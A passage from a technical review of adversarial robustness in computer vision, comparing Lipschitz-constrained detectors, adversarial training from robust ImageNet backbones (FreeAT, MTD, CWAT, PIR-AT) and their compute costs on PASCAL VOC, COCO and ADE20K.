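The constraint clearly improves robustness without adversarial training, though it lowers clean AP50 by up to 22 points. It also raises the score under the regression attack from 2.6 to 33.2, even though the box head is unconstrained. This fits the view that much of the vulnerability starts in the backbone, although AP50's tolerance for misplaced boxes may also explain part of the gain.

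Combining the constraint with adversarial training gives a less clear benefit. SLipSSD with MTD does better than the ordinary SSD with MTD on the four attacks that MTD doesn't train against, by as much as 15 points on mislabelling. But a real attacker would pick the most damaging attack, and by that standard the ordinary SSD is slightly ahead, at 15.1 compared with 13.2.

The budgets are also fairly small. SSD's input has 270,000 values, and changing every one by 8/255 would give a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 16.3. A budget of 3 spread evenly over the image is about 1.5/255 per value, although an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate it on one object.

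An appendix to *LipSSD* applies the same constraints to FCOS, including its feature pyramid. On KITTI, this lowered clean AP50 from 78.7 to 74.7 and raised AP50 under the classification attack from 35.1 to 69.0. That attack had a budget of only 1, on much larger images. The experiment constrained the backbone, pyramid and head together, so it doesn't show how much the pyramid contributed.

This design can't yet use a downloaded robust backbone, because its orthogonality constraints rule out existing pretrained weights. The detectors have to be trained from scratch on the detection data, and training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD. *LipSSD* suggests pretraining a constrained backbone on ImageNet to recover clean accuracy on datasets such as PASCAL VOC.

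## Adversarial training of a detector from a robust backbone

A head trained only on clean images can undo much of a backbone's robustness, so the whole detector can be trained on perturbed images instead. Li and colleagues did this with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, starting from a robust backbone and updating it slowly. At ε = 8/255, the detector scored 32.2 AP50 under the classification attack and 69.7 on clean images, compared with 19.0 and 58.5 for adversarial training from a clean backbone.

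### The recipe

1. Load a backbone that someone has already trained adversarially on ImageNet. Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50 published by Salman's group.
2. Train the whole detector on perturbed detection images, using a fast form of adversarial training called FreeAT with four replays per batch.
3. Use the AdamW optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight. Its learning rate here is 0.0001.
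4. Give the backbone a tenth of that rate, 0.00001.

Everything else stays at the detector's default settings, and the architecture doesn't change. The low backbone learning rate should preserve the robust features while the new layers learn at normal speed. Li and colleagues chose AdamW because modern detectors such as DETR tend to use it, although work on robust classifiers often recommends SGD, the simpler standard optimizer.

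### How FreeAT works

Ordinary adversarial training is slow because it runs separate passes through the network for the attack and for the weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoids the extra passes by using one backward pass for both.

For a detector with weights θ and detection loss $\mathcal{L}$, FreeAT starts with a perturbation δ of zero and works as follows:

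1. Take a batch of images $x$, add δ, and run the detector on $x+\delta$.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives both the weight gradient $g_\theta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ and the pixel gradient $g_{\text{adv}} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$.
3. Update the weights with $g_\theta$.
4. Update the perturbation with the other gradient:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

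5. Go back to step 1 with the same images, until the batch has had $m$ rounds.
6. Move to the next batch, keeping the current δ.

To keep total compute constant, FreeAT divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$. A 24-epoch schedule with $m = 4$ therefore makes six passes through PASCAL VOC, but updates the weights four times on each batch. With batches of 64 images, that is about 6,200 updates, the same as in 24 epochs of ordinary training. Training with ten PGD steps would need eleven times as many forward and backward passes for the same number of updates.

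The perturbations vary in quality. In the first round, the batch gets a perturbation left over from different images, which probably does little harm. The next three rounds use perturbations that have been updated for one, two and three steps on the current images. Each step has the full size ε, which is too coarse for a reliable test of robustness but seems good enough for training.

The best evidence for that comes from classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained one network using FreeAT with eight replays and another using seven-step PGD. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the FreeAT network had 46.8% accuracy and the other had 45.8%. Training took 785 minutes with FreeAT and 5,418 minutes with PGD. Extending the attack to 100 steps lowered the FreeAT network's accuracy only to 46.2%, so its robustness doesn't seem to depend on the attack being short.

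"Free" means requiring no extra compute compared with an ordinary training run of the same length. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that the method still needed over 200 epochs and ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, whereas ordinary training takes minutes.

### MTD and CWAT

Before this recipe, researchers working on robust detectors focused on finding better training perturbations and used backbones without adversarial pretraining. Their two main methods are MTD and CWAT.

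Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, introduced MTD after observing that the gradients of the classification and box losses often point in different directions. A perturbation that raises the sum of the two may therefore be a poor compromise. MTD instead makes two perturbed copies of each image, both starting from the same random point $\tilde{x}$ within the budget:

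$$x_{\text{cls}} = \text{clip}\big(\tilde{x} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}})\big), \qquad x_{\text{loc}} = \text{clip}\big(\tilde{x} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

Here the clipping keeps each copy within ε of the original image. MTD then computes the total detection loss for each copy and trains on the one with the higher loss. This original algorithm chooses once per image, while Li and colleagues' formula for MTD takes the larger loss for each object.

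In Zhang and Wang's tests of SSD on PASCAL VOC, MTD scored 29.1 AP50 under the classification attack, compared with 18.3 for training on the summed loss. Li and colleagues found no such advantage in their SSD tests.

CWAT tries to balance the objects in an image. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, noted that a few objects with very large losses, or a class with many objects, can dominate the gradient. Their attack therefore caps each loss at β = 6, averages within each class, and then averages over classes:

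$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CWAT}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\Big[\min\big(\ell_{\text{cls}}^{(j)}, \beta\big) + \min\big(\ell_{\text{reg}}^{(j)}, \beta\big)\Big].$$

$C$ is the number of classes in the image, and $n_c$ is the number of SSD's reference boxes that match objects of class $c$. If a bus matches 20 boxes and a bottle matches two, a plain sum gives the bus ten times the weight, while this loss weights them equally. The cap also removes the gradient from any loss above β, so the attack focuses on objects where it hasn't yet fooled the detector, much as the masked losses do in segmentation.

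Both ideas helped in some tests. In a simpler version that caps only the total classification loss and the total box loss, a cap of 6 raised AP50 under ten-step PGD from 17.3 to 21.8 but lowered clean AP50 from 46.9 to 43.0. Averaging by class raised the score under attack on COCO from 10.0 to 14.2 but made little difference on PASCAL VOC, where most images contain few classes.

Chen and colleagues also used FreeAT with four replays, starting from an ordinary pretrained SSD. Fast adversarial training of detectors therefore already existed, and the new parts of the recipe are the robust backbone, its low learning rate and AdamW.

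### Clean and robust backbones on PASCAL VOC

Li and colleagues trained detectors with MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training, using both the earlier approach and their own recipe. The table gives AP50 on clean images and under the classification attack at 8/255.

| Detector | Training perturbations | Clean backbone, clean images | Clean backbone, attacked | Recipe, clean images | Recipe, attacked |
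|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Plain detection loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| | MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 70.0 | 30.8 |
| | CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 69.0 | 32.2 |
| SSD | Plain detection loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.2 | 25.2 |
| | MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 58.3 | 25.1 |
| | CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 57.4 | 27.7 |

The recipe improves both scores in every row. For Faster R-CNN, it adds about 13 points under attack, while the choice of training perturbations changes the result by at most 1.4 points. The gains are similar under the other two attacks. With plain adversarial training, AP50 rises from 40.3 to 51.8 under the regression attack and from 21.8 to 34.4 under the class-weighted attack.

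On clean images, a detector trained with this recipe still scores 10.7 points below an ordinarily trained Faster R-CNN, which scores 80.4. Adversarial training from a clean backbone loses 21.9 points, about twice as much.

SSD gains only 4.5 to 6.7 points under attack. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains on Faster R-CNN to its higher input resolution (1000 × 600 pixels instead of 300 × 300), but the detectors differ in many other ways. The SSD comparison may also involve a change of backbone architecture, because SSD normally uses VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and the only robust backbone that Li and colleagues name for these runs is a ResNet-50.

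### Three different heads on COCO

The COCO experiments use a smaller budget of 4/255. They cover three very different detectors, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, all with ResNet-50 backbones. The table gives AP50 for ordinary training and for both adversarial routes.

| Detector | Training | Clean images | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
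| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | Adversarial, clean backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| | Recipe | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| | Adversarial, clean backbone | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| | Recipe | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| | Adversarial, clean backbone | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
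| | Recipe | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

The recipe adds 6.9 to 9.3 points of AP50 under the classification attack and 4.3 to 11.0 points on clean images. The gain is negligible only for DN-DETR under the regression attack, at 0.2 points. On clean images, the recipe still scores 13 to 14 points below ordinary training. Faster R-CNN, for example, drops from 62.2 to 49.3.

The relative gain is smaller on COCO than on PASCAL VOC. For Faster R-CNN, the recipe raises the score under attack by 37% on COCO and by 69% on VOC. That would make sense if a robust backbone mainly makes up for a lack of detection data, since COCO has seven times as many training images. However, the two experiments also differ in budget and number of classes.

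Under the classification attack, the three recipe-trained detectors score within 2.5 points of each other. Li and colleagues conclude that the head may not be critical for robustness once the backbone is robust. But the scores were even closer with clean backbones, at 17.7 to 18.6, so the robust backbone doesn't explain the similarity. The class-weighted attack also produces a wider spread among the recipe-trained detectors, from 24.0 to 29.3. Taking the most damaging of the three attacks for each detector gives 25.5 for Faster R-CNN, 24.0 for FCOS and 27.4 for DN-DETR. On that measure, the head still matters somewhat among these detectors, but less than the recipe, since changing the head makes a difference of at most 3.4 points while the recipe adds 6.9 to 9.9.

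Two studies of detectors without adversarial training also suggest that robustness depends on the backbone. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* computed perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, using 40 steps at 16/255. These reduced the mAP of a RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone from 28.7 to 2.2, but that of a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. Changing the head gave far less protection than changing the backbone. *Robust Onion* (2026) reports that open-vocabulary detectors, which can look for classes beyond a fixed list, have similar robustness to image noise when their backbones are similar. It did not test adversarial attacks.

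### What the robust backbone contributes

The recipe changes the starting weights, the optimizer and the backbone's learning rate, so the overall gain could come from any of them. Li and colleagues varied these on PASCAL VOC, using Faster R-CNN and plain adversarial training. The table gives the backbone's learning rate relative to that of the rest of the detector, and the last column is AP50 under the classification attack.

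| Starting weights | Optimizer | Backbone rate | Clean images | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet backbone | SGD | 1 | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| | AdamW | 1 | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Backbone of a clean-trained VOC detector | SGD | 1 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| | AdamW | 1 | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | 1 | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| | SGD | 0.1 | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| | SGD | 0 (frozen) | 61.9 | 28.8 |
| | AdamW | 1 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
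| | AdamW | 0.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| | AdamW | 0 (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

The main baseline (58.5 and 19.0) is fairly strong because its backbone had already been trained for detection on clean VOC images, which gave better results than starting directly from a clean ImageNet backbone.

The SGD rows at the full backbone learning rate isolate the effect of the starting weights. Replacing the baseline's weights with the robust backbone's raises AP50 from 58.5 to 64.7 on clean images and from 19.0 to 29.0 under attack. Lowering the backbone learning rate then adds 3.2 points on clean images and 2.1 under attack, and switching to AdamW adds another 1.8 and 1.1. When the changes are made in this order, the robust backbone accounts for 6.2 of the 11.2 points gained on clean images and 10.0 of the 13.2 gained under attack.

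With AdamW at the full backbone learning rate, however, the robust backbone has almost no advantage over the baseline's weights. It scores 54.2 on clean images and 21.2 under attack, compared with 54.2 and 20.0 for the baseline's. Someone who downloads a robust backbone but keeps the default learning rate could therefore lose nearly all of the benefit.

The optimizers' different step sizes may explain this. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW divides the gradient by its recent typical size, so a steady gradient moves a weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. With the settings used here (a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9 for SGD), a steady gradient $g$ moves a weight by about $0.1g$ per update under SGD and about 0.0001 under AdamW. AdamW moves the weight further whenever $g$ is below 0.001. Such small gradients are probably common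 in a backbone that already works well, but Li and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved.

Freezing the backbone gives 64.5 on clean images and 30.0 under attack, 2.2 points below the full recipe's attacked score. The frozen backbone was adversarially trained only on ImageNet classification, and only the pyramid and head were trained on perturbed detection images. The detector can therefore get most of its robustness without further training of the robust backbone. Slow updates to the backbone mainly improve clean accuracy, by 5.2 points.

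Li and colleagues don't report a run with a clean backbone at a tenth of the normal learning rate, which would be a useful comparison. Such a run would probably do badly, because a clean backbone has to change a lot to become robust. On COCO, no ablation separates the effect of the starting weights from that of the other changes. The results also appear to come from single runs, so a difference as small as the 1.1 points from AdamW could be noise.

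### Choosing the learning rate and replay count

The backbone rate has a fairly wide safe range below 0.1, but not above it. These are the results with AdamW on PASCAL VOC:

| Backbone rate | Clean images | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.5 | 30.8 |
| 0.05 | 69.0 | 31.1 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 54.2 | 21.2 |

Doubling the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score by 6.3 points on clean images and 3.7 under attack, which is worse than freezing the backbone. Dividing the rate by ten lowers the score much less, so a low rate is the safer starting point for a new detector. The best rate may differ for another dataset or backbone, although 0.1 also worked on COCO.

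Choosing the replay count involves a tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. The next table compares three replay counts against full PGD training, which used ten steps of size 2/255 for each weight update. The pass counts are calculated on the assumption that every run used the 24-epoch schedule.

| Training | Passes through the dataset | Clean images | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAT, 2 replays | 12 | 75.7 | 25.7 |
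| FreeAT, 4 replays | 6 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| FreeAT, 6 replays | 4 | 64.7 | 31.1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24 | 68.9 | 32.4 |

With two replays, half of the weight updates use leftover perturbations and the other half use perturbations with only one step on the current images. This weaker training gives less robustness but keeps clean AP50 within 4.7 points of an ordinary detector. The detector still scores much higher under attack than the 19.0 from a clean backbone, so two replays may be a good choice when clean accuracy matters most. Six replays give lower clean accuracy and less robustness than four, perhaps because the detector makes too few passes through the data.

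Full PGD training gives almost the same result as four replays. It probably takes about eleven times as much compute as the recipe, because ten-step PGD needs eleven passes per weight update where FreeAT needs one. Li and colleagues list it as 20×, but that figure may be a multiple of a 12-epoch schedule, a unit detection researchers also use for training length. The recipe itself is a 2× schedule in that unit.

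### Longer training and the cost of pretraining

Longer adversarial training doesn't make up for starting from a clean backbone. Li and colleagues extended training from a clean backbone to what they call 10×, which means either ten times the original length or, in schedule units, 120 epochs. Robustness improved slightly, then levelled off well below the recipe's result after 24 epochs. Doubling the recipe's own schedule didn't help much either, raising clean AP50 from 69.7 to 70.1 but lowering the score under attack from 32.2 to 31.2.

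These experiments leave out the computation used to pretrain the robust backbone. Adversarial training on ImageNet usually takes two or three PGD steps per update, so it requires three or four times as much computation as ordinary pretraining. On a typical 90-epoch ImageNet schedule, the extra steps process between 230 and 350 million images. The PASCAL VOC fine-tuning recipe processes about 400,000 images, each with roughly twelve times as many pixels. By this rough estimate, the additional pretraining takes 50 to 70 times as much backbone computation as the fine-tuning.

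The longer clean-backbone run therefore doesn't match the recipe's total computation. But if robustness has already levelled off, more passes over the same 16,551 images probably won't close the gap. ImageNet's advantage more likely comes from having many more images. A good test would be to start from a clean backbone, train the detector adversarially on COCO, and then fine-tune it adversarially on PASCAL VOC. If the resulting detector were as robust as the recipe's, the adversarial training wouldn't need to happen on ImageNet.

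Most builders can download a robust ResNet-50 instead of pretraining one, but someone who needs an unusual architecture may have to do the adversarial pretraining themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that FreeAT could reduce the compute needed for adversarial pretraining to about that of ordinary pretraining. Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet classifier with FreeAT in about two days on four GPUs.

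### FROD-DAT and more recent work

FROD-DAT also uses a robust backbone, but it adds adversarial training only in the later epochs. Its Faster R-CNN scores 66.9 on clean PASCAL VOC images and 25.0 under attack, compared with 69.7 and 32.2 for the recipe. Both attacks raise the classification loss with perturbations of up to 8/255, but Awais and colleagues ran ten steps against FROD-DAT, while Li and colleagues ran 20 against the recipe. The recipe's test was therefore probably harder, which makes its lead more convincing. The size of the lead is less certain because the two groups also used different training lengths, batch sizes and optimizers, and possibly different robust checkpoints.

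FROD's published lead over the earlier methods is less certain. Its table labels the PASCAL VOC results for ordinary training, MTD, TOAT and CWAT as RetinaNet results, but they are identical, to three decimal places, to those Chen and colleagues published for SSD with a VGG-16 backbone. Awais and colleagues therefore compared their RetinaNet with a different detector on a different backbone. This also explains why their clean AP50 for ordinary training is 75.2 in that table but 64.8 in another, as the higher figure is for SSD.

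No independent group appears to have repeated the recipe's comparison of clean and robust backbones under ℓ∞ attacks, or published results that contradict it. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reuse the robust backbone and FreeAT to train detectors against printed patches and textures, but two of them also worked on the original recipe. *LipSSD* takes a different approach and tests under ℓ2 attacks, so its scores don't show which method is better. Li and colleagues have published their code and trained detectors, so another group could run longer attacks on those models, then retrain the clean and robust versions with several random seeds.

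## Adversarial training of a segmentation network from a robust backbone

A robust backbone also helps a segmentation network. With the same adversarial training, networks that start from a robust backbone keep about 4 to 6 points more mIoU at ε = 4/255 than those that start from a clean one. On PASCAL VOC, however, networks that start from a clean backbone catch up if they are trained for six times as long, which didn't happen with detectors. Most of the evidence comes from Croce and colleagues, who call their method PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Models AT).

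### The PIR-AT procedure

1. Load an ImageNet classifier that someone has already trained adversarially under the ℓ∞ norm, without its last layer.
2. Attach a decoder with random weights.
3. Add the background as a class of its own, which makes 21 classes on PASCAL VOC and 151 on ADE20K.
4. Perturb every training image with two or five steps of PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, at ε = 4/255, and update all the weights on the perturbed images.

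The other settings mostly follow the usual practice for each architecture. The PGD step size is 0.01, or about 2.6/255, so even two steps can reach the perturbation limit. PIR-AT uses full PGD, whereas the detection recipe uses FreeAT.

The main experiments use UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. The robust version of this backbone classifies 72.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 49.5% under attack at 4/255. The clean version scores 80.9% and 0%. Both have the same architecture, so two runs with the same number of steps and epochs differ only in their starting weights.

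### Why the best attack losses don't train the best networks

Croce and colleagues test with SEA, an attack that uses three losses and works better than PGD on cross-entropy. They also tried using SEA's losses for training, but got no improvement.

Adversarial training uses a loss twice, first to find the perturbation and then to update the weights. The SEA losses reduce the influence of pixels that the network already misclassifies. This helps an attacker, who has nothing more to gain from those pixels, but training has to correct those errors. A misclassified pixel would contribute nothing to the weight update with masked cross-entropy, and very little with the Jensen-Shannon loss.

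This argument applies only to the weight update. A stronger attack could still find better training perturbations, and the evidence on that is mixed. Halmosi and colleagues trained PSPNets from a clean backbone on perturbed images only, using three steps of either PGD or SegPGD, and ran their ten attacks on them at 8/255. On PASCAL VOC, the two networks kept almost the same mIoU, 5.4 with PGD and 5.9 with SegPGD. On Cityscapes, SegPGD did better, at 20.3 compared with 16.4 for PGD.

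### DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT as training methods

The two best-known earlier methods tried to improve the training procedure and kept a clean backbone. Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) introduced one of them, DDC-AT, in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. They attributed this loss to clean pixels close to a decision boundary. Such a pixel and its perturbed copy get different predictions, so it is hard to train one set of layers on both.

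DDC-AT gives the network three branches on a shared backbone. The main branch handles all perturbed pixels and the clean pixels whose predicted class stays the same under attack. An auxiliary branch handles the clean pixels whose predicted class changes. A mask branch learns to predict which clean pixels will change class, using labels from comparing the network's predictions before and after the attack. As training goes on, fewer pixels change class, and the main branch ends up handling nearly all pixels. The other two branches can then be removed, so the finished network is no larger than an ordinary one.

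In the original tests on PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet trained this way kept 33.8 mIoU after six attack steps, compared with 27.9 for simpler adversarial training. Xu and colleagues wrote that running 10 or 20 steps changed the mean by no more than 2.5%, and took this as a sign that the attack had converged. But when Gu and colleagues attacked the public weights, mIoU fell by a third between 10 and 20 steps, and the SEA attack later reduced it to zero.

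SegPGD-AT is a simpler method that splits each batch in half, perturbs one half with three or seven steps of SegPGD, and adds the cross-entropy losses of the two halves. When Gu and colleagues tested PSPNets with 100 steps of PGD, those trained with SegPGD kept more mIoU than those trained with PGD, but the gap varied widely. On Cityscapes, training with three attack steps gave an mIoU of 13.0 with SegPGD and 4.0 with PGD, while training with seven gave 23.1 and 22.8. On PASCAL VOC, SegPGD led by 0.6 points with three steps and by 2.3 with seven. These differences may not mean much, because networks that Halmosi and colleagues retrained with the same code had almost no robustness under stronger attacks.

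Both methods start from a clean backbone and train on batches in which half the images are clean. The half-clean batches are the more likely cause of the collapse, because the networks that Halmosi and colleagues trained from a clean backbone on only perturbed images kept some robustness.

### Clean and robust starts on PASCAL VOC

The table shows results for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone under SEA. The last column gives the training compute, measured as the number of epochs times $k+1$, where $k$ is the number of attack steps. For ordinary training over 50 epochs, this would be 50.

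| Backbone | Steps | Epochs | Clean mIoU | Pixel accuracy, 4/255 | mIoU, 4/255 | mIoU, 8/255 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 150 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 150 |
| Clean | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 900 |
| Clean | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 86.7 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 300 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 300 |
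| Clean | 5 | 300 | 92.8% pixel accuracy, 75.5 mIoU | 88.6 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 1,800 |

Adversarial training with two attack steps for 50 epochs works only when the network starts from a robust backbone. Under attacks of size 4/255, the trained network reaches 86.7% pixel accuracy when it starts from a robust backbone and 2.6% when it starts from a clean one.

The failed network scores 77.4 on clean images, about the same as an ordinarily trained one (77.2). It seems to have learned to resist the two-step attack without becoming robust. Gu and colleagues describe a similar failure in classifiers trained on single-step attacks, which resist only single-step attacks because their gradients no longer lead to damaging perturbations. Croce and colleagues don't test whether this happened here. If it did, it wasn't permanent, since 300 epochs of the same training give 59.6 mIoU.

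They contrast the failure with ImageNet classification, where 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training are enough to make a classifier robust. But an ImageNet epoch has about 150 times as many images as their VOC training set, which has 8,498. Training from a clean backbone may have failed because it used too little data, not because segmentation is harder.

With five attack steps and 50 epochs, training works from both initializations, but the robust one scores 2.1 points higher on clean images, 5.9 higher at 4/255 and 6.4 higher at 8/255. With a larger backbone, ConvNeXt-S, the gains under attack are similar, at 4.4 and 5.9 points.

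The clean-start rows also show that extra attack steps are a better use of computation than extra epochs. Training with five attack steps for 50 epochs takes a third as much computation as training with two steps for 300 epochs. It gives about the same mIoU at 4/255 and a much higher one at 8/255, though clean mIoU is 3.2 points lower.

Halmosi and colleagues measured 32.8 mIoU for the ConvNeXt-T network at 8/255, close to the 34.6 under SEA, so their tests broadly support the PIR-AT score. The network also classified 53% of foreground pixels correctly, so its robustness doesn't come only from the background. They didn't test a clean-start UPerNet, so it's unclear whether the robust backbone reduces or worsens the loss of small objects. In 2025, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* still used a PIR-AT network as its example of a robust segmentation model.

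### ADE20K

ADE20K is much harder, with 150 object and scene classes instead of 20. Croce and colleagues trained two architectures on it: UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, and Segmenter with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Segmenter has 26 million parameters, fewer than half as many as UPerNet. The scores are mIoU under SEA.

| Network | Backbone | Steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
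| UPerNet | Clean | 2 | 128 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 384 |
| | Robust | 2 | 128 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 384 |
| | Robust | 5 | 32 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 192 |
| | Clean | 5 | 128 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 768 |
| | Robust | 5 | 128 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 768 |
| Segmenter | Robust | 5 | 32 | 26.0 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 192 |
| | Clean | 5 | 128 | 26.8 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 768 |
| | Robust | 5 | 128 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 768 |

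Two-step training from a clean backbone also fails here, even with 128 epochs. The resulting UPerNet has only 5.1 mIoU at a perturbation budget of 0.5/255 and 0 mIoU at 1/255.

With five attack steps and 128 epochs, starting from a robust backbone adds 4.4 points at 4/255 for UPerNet and 3.8 for Segmenter. These gains are smaller in points than those on PASCAL VOC but proportionally larger, because the scores are so low. For both networks, 32 epochs from a robust backbone give more robustness than 128 epochs from a clean one, with about one point less clean mIoU. Extending UPerNet's training from 32 to 128 epochs with the robust backbone mainly improves clean accuracy, from 25.2 to 31.7, and adds nothing at 8/255.

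Croce and colleagues write that the gains in robustness don't reduce clean performance much. That is true on PASCAL VOC, where the five-step network loses two points compared with ordinary training. On ADE20K, the robust UPerNet loses more than nine points compared with an ordinary one, which scores 41.1 when the background counts as a class. The network trained from a robust backbone with two attack steps may be the better choice for someone who cares about clean performance and expects only small perturbations. It scores 34.7 on clean images and 15.1 at 4/255, but almost nothing at 8/255.

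### PSPNet

PIR-AT can be compared most directly with DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT on PSPNet, because all three methods used it with a ResNet-50. Croce and colleagues started PIR-AT from a robust ResNet-50 that Salman's group had trained, with 35% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255. After 50 epochs of five-step adversarial training, the PSPNet scores 68.9 mIoU on clean VOC images, 47.7 at 4/255 and 11.2 at 8/255. DDC-AT and the simpler method of Xu and colleagues both score zero at 4/255.

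However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone. The older networks were trained on half-clean batches with only three attack steps, and there is no PSPNet trained from a clean backbone with PIR-AT's other settings. The nearest substitute is the PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained with three steps of PGD on perturbed images only. It scores 24.3 on clean images and 5.4 under their ten attacks at 8/255. A network that labelled every pixel as background would score 3.5, so this PSPNet had barely learned to segment.

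The PIR-AT network scores far higher on clean images and about twice as high under attack. Part of its lead on clean images probably comes from its training budget of 4/255, about half of what Halmosi and colleagues used.

### What the robust start costs

Croce and colleagues say that PIR-AT can cut training time by a factor of up to six. The figure comes from the VOC results, where 50 epochs of PIR-AT, which starts from a robust backbone, match or beat 300 epochs of adversarial training from a clean one with the same number of attack steps. With five steps, the two runs take as long as 300 and 1,800 epochs of ordinary training. PIR-AT therefore still takes six times as long as ordinary training for 50 epochs.

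The factor of six leaves out the adversarial training of the backbone on ImageNet. For the ConvNeXt-T, this took 300 epochs with two attack steps, which makes three passes per update. With 1.28 million ImageNet images, that is

$$300 \times 3 \times 1.28 \text{ million} \approx 1.15 \text{ billion image passes}.$$

A clean backbone needs pretraining too. If that also takes 300 epochs, it requires 380 million passes, about 770 million fewer than the robust backbone.

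Training the segmentation network takes 8,498 × 1,800, or 15.3 million, passes from a clean backbone and 2.5 million from a robust one, a saving of about 12.7 million. The VOC training crops are 473 pixels square, with 4.5 times as many pixels as a 224-pixel ImageNet image, so the extra pretraining is equivalent to about 170 million passes on VOC crops. Counting only the backbone's computation, the extra pretraining takes about 13 times as much computation as it saves on one VOC network.

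This overstates the gap because each segmentation pass also runs the decoder, which in UPerNet has about as many parameters as the backbone and works on large feature maps. If a full pass took ten times as much computation as the backbone alone, the extra pretraining would use only about a third more computation than it saves.

So the factor of six holds for someone who can download the backbone. Someone who has to pretrain one for a single VOC network probably saves nothing, but pretraining becomes worthwhile if several networks share the backbone. Shorter pretraining may also be enough. The robust ConvNeXt-S had only 50 epochs of two-step training on ImageNet, and the segmentation network built on it did about as well as the one built on ConvNeXt-T, though the larger size of ConvNeXt-S may have made up for the shorter pretraining.

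### Why a clean start catches up on PASCAL VOC

After 300 epochs of five-step training, the network from a clean backbone has 64.8 mIoU at 4/255 and 35.1 at 8/255. The network from a robust backbone has 64.9 and 34.6 after 50 epochs. Differences this small could easily be noise, since Croce and colleagues repeated the attacks with several random seeds but don't report repeated training runs. On this dataset, the robust backbone saves a lot of computation but doesn't make the network more robust than long training from a clean backbone does.

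With longer training, a robust backbone might still lead to a more robust network than a clean one. An appendix describes a PIR-AT network trained for 300 epochs with five attack steps as the most robust, but shows only pictures of its output. Without its scores, the comparison is between a long run from a clean backbone and a short run from a robust one.

Detectors behaved differently, as long adversarial training from a clean backbone levelled off well below the recipe with a robust one. There are several possible reasons:

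- **More labels per image.** A VOC crop has about 224,000 pixels, nearly all of them labelled, while a detection image has a few labelled boxes. The segmentation network may therefore learn more robustness from the same number of photographs.
- **A stronger training attack.** The long segmentation run used five PGD steps. With two steps, 300 epochs from a clean start reached only 16.6 mIoU at 8/255, less than half as much. The detectors probably trained with FreeAT, whose perturbations are cruder.
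- **A smaller budget.** The segmentation networks trained at 4/255 and the VOC detectors at 8/255. Resisting larger perturbations may take more data than PASCAL VOC has.
- **A different backbone.** ConvNeXt-T becomes more robust than ResNet-50 when both have adversarial training on ImageNet, and it may also learn robustness more easily from a small dataset.

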